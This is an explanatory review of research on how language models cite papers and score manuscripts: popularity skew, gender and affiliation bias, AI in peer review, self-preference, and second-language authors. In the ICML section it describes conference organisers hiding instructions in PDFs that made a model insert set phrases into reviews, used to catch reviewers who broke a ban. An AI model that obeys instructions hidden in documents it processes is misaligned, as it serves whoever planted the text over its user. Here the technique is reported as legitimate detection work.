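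Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then each answered 120 prompts, half asking for a short literature review and half for a position piece. Each prompt came with 30 randomly drawn papers, of which the model could cite at most ten. This limit was needed because in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism.

The baseline was a lottery that chose the same number of papers from the same 30. Because chance alone gives some papers more citations than others, the most cited tenth of the papers (12 out of 120) received 15.6% of the lottery's citations rather than 10%. The table shows six of the models, with the shares converted into counts out of 1,200 citations (ten for each prompt).

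| Selector | Share going to the top 12 papers | Citations out of 1,200 | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 362 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 340 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 334 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 325 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 292 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 280 | 2 |
| Lottery | 15.6% | 187 | 0 |

In the lottery, the 12 most-cited papers received about 16 citations each. The 12 papers that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited most received about 30 each. A paper appeared in only about 30 prompts, so the model must have cited these 12 in the great majority of the prompts where they appeared.

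The papers that received nothing are even harder to put down to luck. A paper has a one in four chance of appearing in any prompt. If the model has no favourites, it then has about a one in three chance of selection. Its chance of receiving no citation in 120 prompts is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}\right)^{120}\approx 0.00003,$$

or about 3 in 100,000. Yet every model left at least two papers uncited, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 20.

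### One preference in eleven models

Alemohammad and colleagues recorded how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. They call this list of 120 numbers the model's preference map. The average correlation between two models' maps was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single shared pattern accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation among the maps. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. In a typical panel, 19% of the papers received no citations from any of the eleven models.

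This agreement matters for authors because a paper that one model omits is much less likely to be selected by another. When one professor overlooks a paper, another with different tastes may still assign it.

The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied ones. For instance, "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" ranked near the top, and a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions ranked near the bottom. The experiment didn't measure who writes the applied papers, so it doesn't show whether the preference disadvantages any group.

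The team ran two tests to show that the preference depends on a paper's content. They first moved each title and abstract to a different record, leaving the invented authors, years and list positions in place, and the citations followed the text. They then had all eleven models rewrite every title and abstract. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed, and the correlation with its original map was at least 0.96 for the four cleanest rewrites.

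The rewriting means a model can't recognise a paper by its exact wording, but it might still recognise the ideas. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned the field's citation habits or share a tendency to favour papers that read as citable. The second is more worrying for new authors because it could count against a paper that no model had seen.

### Eight experts

The models concentrated their citations on fewer papers than human experts did. Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts the same task to test whether the models were choosing papers that any competent reader would find more relevant. The experts completed 53 of the 120 prompts. Their top tenth of papers received 18.9% of citations, compared with 18.7% for a lottery on those prompts, and they left two papers uncited, about what chance would produce. On the same prompts, the models gave their top tenth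 between 24.5% and 31.9% of citations and left 8 to 26 papers uncited.

The experts only had to select papers, while the models had to write. But the models concentrated their citations just as much when the team asked them only for a list of papers.

One of the eight experts completed 41 of the 53 prompts, which makes the human comparison much weaker than it appears. The team removed this person's answers and found the same pattern, but only 12 prompts remained, in which each paper would have appeared about three times. A stable preference would be hard to detect with so little data.

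The experts may also have shown no pattern because they didn't choose carefully. All 30 papers in a panel were on the right topic, so an expert might reasonably have decided that any ten would do, or might have grown tired of reading abstracts. Careless choices and fair-minded ones would look the same in the statistics. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated that any hidden preference among the experts was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. This is good evidence that the models' ranking isn't what every informed reader would produce, but it doesn't show that the experts made better choices.

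### Mixing models and repeating the process

Combining several models only partly reduces the concentration of their selections, because the models share most of their preferences. Using all eleven equally removed 28% of the average model's excess concentration. The best mixture the team found used only the three least concentrated models and still left about 55%. The best single model left 60%, so most of the reduction came from choosing a less concentrated model, not from combining models.

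Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens when the models' own papers are added to the literature. They used eight models from OpenAI and Google, because the Claude models exceeded the limit of ten references in later rounds. After each round of 120 prompts, they added the 120 texts a model had written to the pool from which they drew the next panels. After eleven additions, the pool held 1,440 papers, of which only the original 120 were real.

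At the start, the models cited a real paper in 33% of its appearances. By the last round this had risen to 63% on average, and to 92% for the model with the strongest preference for real papers. But a panel of 30 now contained only 2.4 real papers on average, and these received about 1.5 of the ten available citations. Real papers' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%, which matches the lottery's first-round figure only by coincidence. A lottery would have given them about 8%, their share of the pool, so the models' preference for real papers partly offset their growing scarcity.

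The likely reason is that real papers compete mainly with one another for the ten places, so each is selected more often as real papers become rarer. To check this, the team compared the same paper across panels within a single round, where chance alone determined how many other real papers it competed with. In the most responsive model, each additional real paper reduced that paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. This supports the explanation, but the models might also have favoured real papers because they were better.

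The models agreed much less on which papers to cite among those they had written than among real papers. The correlation between their citation rates was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for generated ones. Each model still favoured some generated papers over others, but the favourites mostly differed between models.

The experiment could understate long-run concentration because it leaves out the Matthew effect, in which a citation often makes a paper more likely to appear again, through search rankings and word of mouth. On the other hand, it covers only one topic and very short reference lists. The favouritism disappeared when the models could cite freely, so it probably matters more for a chatbot's list of ten papers than for a review article with 200 references.

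### Gender, race and country

The invented surnames in that experiment had their own small effect on the models' preferences. Invented authors and years together accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames. The surnames had a weaker effect in GPT-4.1 mini. A name's length, first letter and family prefix didn't explain the effect. The result shows that names can sway a selection, but not that the models favoured any ethnic group or gender.

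*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) directly tested the effect of author gender on which papers a model selects. The experiment used 660 papers from 22 fields. The candidates for each paper came from its own reference list, so all of them were relevant. The experiment replaced the real authors' names with invented English names that were clearly male or clearly female, and each candidate appeared under both kinds of name. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then selected references, usually ten from a list of 20, 30 or 48.

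If $m$ is the rate at which a model selects papers under male names and $f$ the rate for female names, the measure of bias is

$$\frac{m-f}{m+f}.$$

A score of zero means equal treatment. GPT-4o scored 0.031 when women were in the minority, which means $m$ is about 6.4% larger than $f$. A paper with a 30% chance of selection under women's names would have about a 32% chance under men's. The table converts the overall scores in the same way.

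| Model | Advantage when women were the minority | Advantage when women were the majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Men, 6.4% | Men, 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Men, 2.2% | Men, 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Men, 3.3% | Women, 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | Men, 4.1% | Women, 4.3% |

GPT-4o favoured men in both cases, while the Claude models favoured whichever gender was more common on the list. GPT-4o mini's bias was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. When the list was evenly split, none of the four models showed a detectable bias. Real lists are rarely even, though, and a preference for the majority helps men wherever men wrote most of the literature. The bias also varied by field, and GPT-4o's was strongest in medicine and agriculture and weakest in the social sciences.

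Jiangen He then instructed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to treat all authors neutrally and not to guess their gender. The bias fell only slightly, and when women were the majority, the preference for them even grew. Removing authors' names would prevent this bias more reliably, though names can help a reader trace a line of research.

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. The shares of men, white scholars and scholars from developed countries didn't differ significantly between the models' lists and the compiled ones. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the compiled lists included, although this could have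 been chance.

This result is reassuring but limited. The expert lists consisted of famous AI researchers, most of them men, so a model could match them perfectly and still reproduce the field's existing inequality. Small lists also make large differences hard to detect. If an expert list had 10 women out of 50 and a model's list had only 4, a standard test wouldn't find the difference significant. Repeating the query adds little evidence if the model keeps naming the same people. Software guessed each scholar's race from their name, and different programs often disagreed.

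The paper recommendations were even weaker evidence, since only 15% of GPT-4o's and 20% of Claude's counted as correct. These figures are low partly because Tian and colleagues counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as a false answer. An earlier paper, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), reports the same finding from the same experiment, so it isn't independent support.

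Tian and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited papers, which seems to contradict Algaba and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the benchmark. The recommended papers had fewer citations than a list of classics that experts had chosen partly for their citations, but they could easily still have far more than the average paper.

The evidence for a popularity skew looks much stronger than the evidence for any demographic skew. Naser, Algaba and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues found the popularity skew by different methods in a total of 15 models. It is also large: GPT-4o more than doubles the share of references from the top 1%. The gender effects are a few percent, vary in direction between models and disappear in balanced lists.

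Models probably favor famous papers more strongly than they favor scholars of a particular gender or race. Every citation adds another copy of a paper's title to the training corpus, whereas a reference list often gives only an author's initials, which carry little information about gender. Developers have also spent years training models to avoid sexist and racist answers, but few would train a model to avoid famous papers, because many users want them.

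But the demographic evidence is more limited as well as weaker. The controlled experiment covered only gender and used models from 2024. The evidence on race and country comes from the most celebrated people in a single discipline, so it does not establish that models treat a sociologist in Lagos the same as one in London.

Jiangen He also cites research showing that women, scholars at less prestigious institutions and racially minoritised authors receive fewer citations on average. A skew towards highly cited papers can therefore disadvantage them even if names have no effect, much as a minimum height rule disadvantages women. A swapped-identity audit would not detect this, because changing the name on a paper doesn't change its citation count.

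### What researchers end up citing

A model's suggestion affects the literature only if an author uses it, and the largest study of actual citations, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a skew toward less popular work. One of its two tests relied on the February 2023 launch of Bing Chat, which added GPT-4 to Microsoft's search engine. The test compared people who reached the preprint server arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After the launch, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

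The other test compared what authors cited before and after their abstracts first showed signs of language model use, relative to similar authors whose abstracts showed none. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had 2.34% less citation impact.

These findings don't directly contradict the audits. Bing Chat searched the web, whereas Algaba and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory. The Bing result is also relative to Google, which may favour popular papers, so Bing Chat could be less skewed than Google and still favour them. Authors can also ignore a model's suggestions or never ask for any. Someone who used ChatGPT only to polish an abstract would count as an adopter, even though the model didn't influence her references.

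The study's evidence of cause and effect is also limited, as its authors acknowledge. The Bing figures include people who never opened the chat. An author might start using a model just as she moves into a newer field, where papers are newer and have had less time to collect citations. The citation effect is very small, and models probably hadn't noticeably concentrated citations by June 2024, when the data end. Since then, models have become much better at searching, and researchers use them for far more of the work.

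Liu and colleagues' experiment is more recent, but it records what a model would cite if no author intervened, so it can't show whether published papers have changed. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) does examine finished papers. Papers written with a model's help cited more references, on a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period. Longer lists should leave more room for little-known work, but the paper cautions that some of the additional references may be only weakly related to the argument. Even a weakly relevant citation may help an overlooked scholar in a promotion review, though it probably brings her few readers.

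## How models score manuscripts and their authors

A model reviewing a manuscript is scoring rather than generating, so an audit can test directly for unequal treatment by swapping the author's identity. The author also has more at stake than with a reading list, because a paper missing from a chatbot's list is still in print, while a rejected one may appear a year late or never.

### Models in peer review

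Computer science has gone furthest in using AI to review papers, mostly at conferences, which review full papers and count for as much as journals. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence added one AI-written review to the human ones for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which checked a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps and then criticised its own draft, for less than a dollar a paper. The reviews were labelled as AI-written and gave no score, and the submissions were anonymous. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

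Unofficial use is harder to see. For *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran detection software on the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The software classed 21% as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells this software, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the software classed none of the conference's human-written reviews from 2022 as entirely AI-generated. ICLR's rules, which it restated after complaints about such reviews, allow reviewers to use a model if they disclose it and take responsibility for its output.

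For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own prose, but not to judge the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs that made a model insert two randomly chosen phrases into its review. This caught 398 reviewers who had broken the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

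Many authors had agreed to either policy, and the organisers imposed the ban on a random tenth of these authors' papers. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. These results are limited evidence of how models affect scores, because the ban only partly changed behaviour. Pangram's detector found signs of AI in about 41% of reviews under the imposed ban and 63% without it. If AI help raised a review's score by 0.2 points, the two groups' mean scores would differ by only 0.2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.04 points, which is about the smallest difference the experiment could detect. The averages also combine all authors, so they could hide gains for some and losses for others.

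Journals are more cautious, at least in their rules. *Nature* and *PNAS* let reviewers use a model only to improve their language, according to Kim and colleagues, while *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer to check whether papers are technically sound.

Models can also grade published work for promotion committees or for national exercises such as Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF). Thelwall (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* that hurried experts already rely on journal rankings and citation counts for this. Models' scores agree weakly to moderately with experts' scores, depending on the field, so they might improve on these shortcuts without being good enough to replace the experts.

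### The same paper from Cambridge and from Lagos

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran a swapped-identity audit on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They asked nine models to review each paper under a series of invented authors. Eight of the authors' institutions ranked high in international tables, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and eight ranked lower, including Rostock, Lagos and Savannah State. Each institution had one male and one female name, so every paper had 16 profiles from higher-ranked institutions to compare with 16 from lower-ranked ones, which makes 256 comparisons.

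They measured the scores in two ways. The *hard rating* is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes in its review when it always chooses the most probable next word. To choose that number, the model first gives a probability to every possible score. The *soft rating* is the average of the possible scores weighted by those probabilities,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{10} r \times P(r),$$

rounded to two decimal places. Suppose a model gives a paper from Cambridge a 78% chance of a 6 and a 22% chance of a 7, and gives the same paper from Lagos 80% and 20%. Both hard ratings are 6, so the comparison is a tie. The soft ratings are 6.22 and 6.20, so Cambridge wins.

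All nine models favoured the stronger institutions. The table gives results for six of them on the accepted papers. Its last column shows the share of comparisons that the stronger institution won, excluding ties. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not compute soft ratings for the two models they could reach only through a company's servers.

| Model | Hard ratings: stronger won / weaker won | Soft ratings: stronger won / weaker won | Stronger institution's share without ties, hard / soft |
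|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% | 74% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% | 61% / 67% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% | 72% / 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% | 70% / 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% | – | 71% / – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% | – | 77% / – |

The last column suggests that Ministral 8B's jump from 4.3% to 68.6% comes mostly from soft ratings breaking ties. With ties excluded, the stronger institution won 74% of Ministral's hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones, and its share was slightly lower on soft ratings in five of the seven models with both kinds of rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest instead that post-training makes such models appear neutral without removing the underlying preference. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because rounding to a whole number would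 hide a small preference in any model, whatever its post-training.

A soft win can also be tiny, since a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of two points. The 68.6% is therefore evidence of a consistent preference, but not necessarily a large one. Someone who reads the score from a single review would rarely notice the preference, but a conference that averaged many runs of the model to rank thousands of papers might.

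To test whether the preference could change a decision, the team set an acceptance threshold for each model from its scores without author information. Of the papers Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had accepted, it rejected 10.3% when the team added a stronger affiliation and 17.5% when the team added a weaker one. Of the papers it had rejected, it accepted 16.7% with a stronger affiliation and 10.3% with a weaker one. A stronger affiliation should not lead to rejection, so many of these switches probably show only that the model's scores are unstable. The gap of six or seven percentage points between stronger and weaker affiliations is a better estimate of the affiliation's effect.

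Some reviews gave the affiliation as a reason. Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another review called Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

The scores could reflect an institution's prestige, its country or the author's apparent ethnicity. The invented authors had names typical of their institution's country. Half of the weaker institutions are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia or Nigeria, while the stronger ones are all in the United States, Europe or China. Which of these factors influenced the scores matters for calling the result discrimination, because ethnicity is a protected ground and working at a low-ranked university is not.

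### Gender, rank and record

The direction of gender bias varies by model, so a journal could reverse it by switching models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared English-sounding male and female names at MIT and at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. On rejected papers from Gondar, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the man the higher hard rating in 19.0% of comparisons and the woman in 13.3%. Mistral Small favored the woman more often, in 10.4% of comparisons compared with 5.3% for the man.

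Seniority had a more consistent effect. The team described the same author as either a senior researcher or an undergraduate. Four of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini, scored the senior researcher higher in more than a quarter of comparisons on accepted papers, and rarely scored the undergraduate higher. Publication record had a similar effect. Every model scored an author with 100 papers in top venues higher than an author with none at least a fifth of the time, and some did so nearly half the time. This is the Matthew effect with the paper held constant, much like the case of the committee that changed its mind about Lord Rayleigh's manuscript.

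### Prestige within one state

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, kept country constant by pairing neighbouring American universities: Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They gave GPT-4o mini ten recent *PNAS* papers from the physical, biological and social sciences under 40 invented author names.

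As an editor, the model scored each paper out of 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a reviewer, it received abstracts from the paper's field for context and gave a score, comments and a recommendation. Each answer came from a separate request, so the simulated editor never read the simulated reviewer's report. The experiment therefore measures bias at each stage but doesn't show whether bias at one stage adds to bias at the other. It produced 402,500 answers, enough to detect very small effects.

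The effects were small. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, which is less than one point for a paper that would otherwise score 80. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A less prestigious university also raised the share of papers the reviewer recommended rejecting from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this increase was barely statistically significant. The editor's decisions to reject without review hardly changed.

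Average differences by gender and race were 0.3% or less. But the gap between women and men in recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. An audit that tested gender and prestige separately would miss this difference.

All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker manuscripts. That seems plausible, since a one-point penalty can't change the decision on a paper that scores ten points above the threshold.

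They also argue that the affiliation was irrelevant to the quality of the work because the text was identical. Identical text doesn't quite establish this, because a reviewer can't see from a manuscript whether the laboratory kept its samples cold or reported every experiment it ran. Someone might reasonably think that a well-equipped university makes such failures less likely. But that would be a reason for extra checks on the data, and hardly for a lower score for the paper's quality. This reasoning also applies best to laboratory science, whereas the penalty was largest in the social sciences.

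GPT-4o mini's assumptions about careers may explain some of this. The team asked a related model to invent academic CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with real figures of 53.7% and 40.8% among full-time American faculty. It also gave tenure far more often at the prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones.

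Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) tested several models on more than 1,000 economics papers. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, the models reliably distinguished strong papers from weak ones, but they scored papers higher under the names of top male economists and elite universities than without any names.

### An audit that found no bias

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that author identity had no effect on scores. He used 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, too recent for his two models to have seen in training. Qwen2.5-VL gave the papers mean scores of 7.43 when anonymous, 7.44 under prestigious affiliations and 7.38 under obscure ones. Pixtral Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

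These results are closer to Howell and colleagues' than the conclusions suggest. Qwen's score was 0.06 points (0.8%) lower for obscure affiliations than for prestigious ones, and Pixtral's was 0.05 points (0.7%) lower. GPT-4o mini's penalties were 1.0% and 0.6%. The two experiments may have measured the same slight preference, but only the one with 80,000 named reviews per prompt was large enough to distinguish it from chance. Alharbi also invented his obscure universities, so the models could not have learned any reputation for them.

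The lack of bias is less reassuring because the models hardly distinguished between papers. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the papers the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted, while the two models' averages for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 8.1. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted in some of the papers, or 78% when he told them to cross-check. A model that gives nearly every paper a similar score will give similar scores to papers from Lagos and Cambridge. If developers make such models better at telling strong papers from weak ones, affiliation may start to affect the scores more.

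All the models in these audits are more than eighteen months old, and several were small or cheap when they came out. The closest test of newer models involves requests for access to research, not manuscripts. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor whom strangers ask for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. Every model granted a request that arrived alone. When they could grant only one of two requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4o tended to choose the person from the Global South, especially one from a low-income country. Two small open models preferred the person from the Global North.

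This shows that a bias against poorer countries isn't inevitable, but the result may not carry over to peer review. A researcher in a poor country has a better claim to a free copy of an article, because she probably can't get one otherwise, but that doesn't give her a better claim to a high score. The two tendencies also don't cancel out, because a scholar who gets the article and then a harsher review has been treated unequally both times.

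### Length, authority and the model's own prose

A model can also disadvantage some authors without reacting to who they are. Ye and colleagues (2024) catalogued twelve biases in models that judge texts, and Tali Otmani applies several of them to scholarly review. Four of these biases are relevant to unequal treatment.

- **Identity.** Scores change when an answer mentions, say, a woman or a refugee. This concerns people in the text as well as its author, so it could affect a study of refugees whoever wrote it.
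- **Authority.** An answer with a false reference to the World Bank beat a correct answer without one. Authors who cite well-known institutions may gain over those whose evidence comes from little-known sources.
- **Length.** An answer scored higher after someone padded it with redundant sentences. Tali Otmani infers that this penalises academic traditions that value brevity.
- **Own text.** A model rated its own answers above better ones, which could reward authors who let a model write for them.

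These tests used short answers to questions, and a manuscript gives a model far more information. Length also sways people. In Kim and colleagues' data, the senior academics who oversaw the reviewing gave higher marks to longer reviews, and in an earlier experiment, evaluators preferred reviews lengthened with text that added no useful information.

Models' preference for their own text has been better tested in real reviewing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which contained model-written text. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between these gaps looks like favouritism.

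AI-assisted reviews' extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers probably isn't mostly favouritism, because those papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind. When Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency fell to about 0.10 points, which could be chance. However, their regressions still show about half a point of favouritism for papers of middling quality, enough to decide the outcome for some of them. Emi found that papers with more AI text got lower scores overall, so if models reward their own prose, the reward is too small to make up for those papers' other weaknesses.

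### Viruses and questionnaires

Subject matter can also affect a score. Thelwall used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to grade 73,489 articles from fifteen health and life science journals on the REF's scale from 1 to 4. He then compared the titles and abstracts of articles that scored above the median with those of articles that scored below it.

| Word | Articles above the median that used it | Articles below the median that used it |
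|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The model gave higher scores to research on viruses and genes than to surveys of students and patients. Thelwall avoids calling this bias because the higher-scoring papers may be better. A questionnaire sent to one nursing school often deserves a lower score for significance than the discovery of how a virus replicates.

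He also argues that some bias exists. A second model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research. If the two models differ systematically on a topic, they can't both be scoring it correctly, so at least one is biased. The argument is sound, but determining which model is wrong, or whether either one undervalues questionnaires, would require expert scores for the same articles.

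Experts might not settle the matter either. In an earlier analysis of the 2021 REF, human assessors tended to give lower scores to articles on education and qualitative research, and higher scores to articles written in the first person. The model's preferences partly resemble theirs. Tali Otmani's claim that automated evaluation disadvantages qualitative researchers is therefore plausible, but they may have been at much the same disadvantage with human assessors.

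### Human reviewers

A biased model should be compared with human reviewers, who are not neutral either. In *single-blind* review the reviewer knows who the author is, and in *double-blind* review neither knows who the other is. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested both at a computer science conference, giving each paper to two reviewers who knew the authors' identities and two who did not. Those who knew were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Howell and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which double-blind review reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

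Later evidence is more mixed. Nielsen and colleagues (2021) found only weak evidence that reviewers of abstracts favoured particular countries or institutions. An analysis of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women. However, Howell and colleagues cite a recent experiment with conference submissions in which affiliation bias persisted and most affected women and first-generation scholars.

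Human reviewers thus show roughly the same pattern as the models: they favor prestige but don't consistently favor men. None of these audits had people and a model score the same manuscripts under the same swapped names, so they can't show which is more biased. If a model reduced the advantage of a Harvard address from five points to one, using it would be an improvement even though an audit would still find bias.

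Human biases differ from one reviewer to the next. A paper with three reviewers may get one who favors Harvard researchers and one who is biased against them, and the average of their scores will be fairer than either. If all three rely on the same model's assessment, their scores share its bias, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### What remains when the name is gone

The obvious remedy is to hide authors' identities, as AAAI, ICLR and ICML already do. Audits that swap those identities therefore apply to single-blind review, which is still common at journals, rather than to the conferences where use of models is best documented. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding and think it should work better for models than for people, because a model has only the text someone gives it.

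Their own experiment shows why that is optimistic. Before it began, GPT-4o mini identified who had written six of the ten papers from the manuscripts alone, without internet access. The papers had circulated earlier as preprints or in the news, and the model had apparently learned the titles along with the names. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them, which a journal could hardly do for every submission. A model is also most likely to recognise work that has already attracted attention, so anonymity would fail most often for famous authors, when their competitors most need its protection.

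Web access makes blinding even harder. The AAAI system could search for related literature when it judged a paper's significance, and a search for an anonymous paper's topic can easily turn up the same paper on a preprint server with its authors' names. Biswas and colleagues told the system to cite only published work and checked the finished reviews for anything that identified the authors. That check would miss cases where a name influenced the review without appearing in it.

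Blinding also removes information that helps some authors. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a paper named an author, and a less prestigious university offset only 0.5 points of that reduction. An author at Bridgewater State would have done slightly better with her name on the paper than without it, though authors at Harvard would have gained more. Because they compete for limited journal space, she is probably still better off when everyone is anonymous.

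A manuscript without a name still contains its topic, its methods, the country its data come from and any traces of the author's first language. Thelwall describes an earlier study in which a model scored articles from only their titles and abstracts, yet tended to give higher scores to those by authors from large Western countries. Those articles may have been better, or the model may have given higher scores to Western subjects and phrasing. A swapped-identity audit can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves the text unchanged.

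The reference list is another clue to who wrote a manuscript, since authors often cite themselves. Alharbi deleted the references from every manuscript for this reason. A journal that did the same would hide the author's identity better, but its reviewers could no longer check whether the author had overlooked earlier work.

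## Writing in English as a second language

A language model can turn a sound but clumsily written manuscript into fluent English within minutes. If generative AI reduces inequality anywhere in scholarship, it should do so for researchers who write in a second language. Whether they keep this benefit depends on how editors, reviewers and readers react to the improved prose.

### What working in English costs

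Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. They chose countries that differed in both income and English proficiency to separate the effects of language from those of having little money. The table compares researchers who had each published one paper in English. Respondents from Britain and Nigeria, where English is an official language, count as native speakers.

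| | Native speakers | Countries with moderate proficiency | Countries with low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a paper | Baseline | 46.6% more | 90.8% more |
| Time to write a paper | Baseline | 50.6% more | 29.8% more |
| Time to prepare a talk | Baseline | 93.7% more | 38.0% more |
| Had a paper rejected over its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Often had to improve the English in revisions | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

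The second-language researchers estimated that they would need less time in their own languages than native English speakers need in English, so they aren't slower in general. Slow reading in English alone took some of them up to 19 extra working days a year. These figures are self-reported, and an author may blame her English for a rejection that had other causes. But faulty memory can hardly explain why second-language researchers reported being asked to improve their English about twelve times as often as native speakers did.

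The gap in writing time disappeared later in researchers' careers, so a model probably saves the most writing time when they are competing for their first jobs.

Money also affected who got help with their English. Japanese scientists often paid professional editors, while scientists from poorer countries with low English proficiency had no help, paid or unpaid, with most of their papers. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help, which is the best argument for letting authors use one.

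### Who writes more with a model

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* measured how much authors' output grew when they started using a model. The team collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). As in their study of citations, they compared adopters with similar non-adopters and dated each author's adoption from their first abstract with signs of model use. They left out core AI topics because that field was growing quickly anyway.

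Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The team had no record of researchers' first languages, so they inferred them from names and institutions. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

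The size of these gains is doubtful. Because the study dates adoption from a paper, an author entering a busy period is more likely to be counted as an adopter just as her output rises. The team acknowledges that adoption dates may depend on productivity, which could inflate everyone's gain but doesn't obviously explain why the gain was larger for researchers with Asian names. The models also dated from 2023 and early 2024, and wrote much worse than today's.

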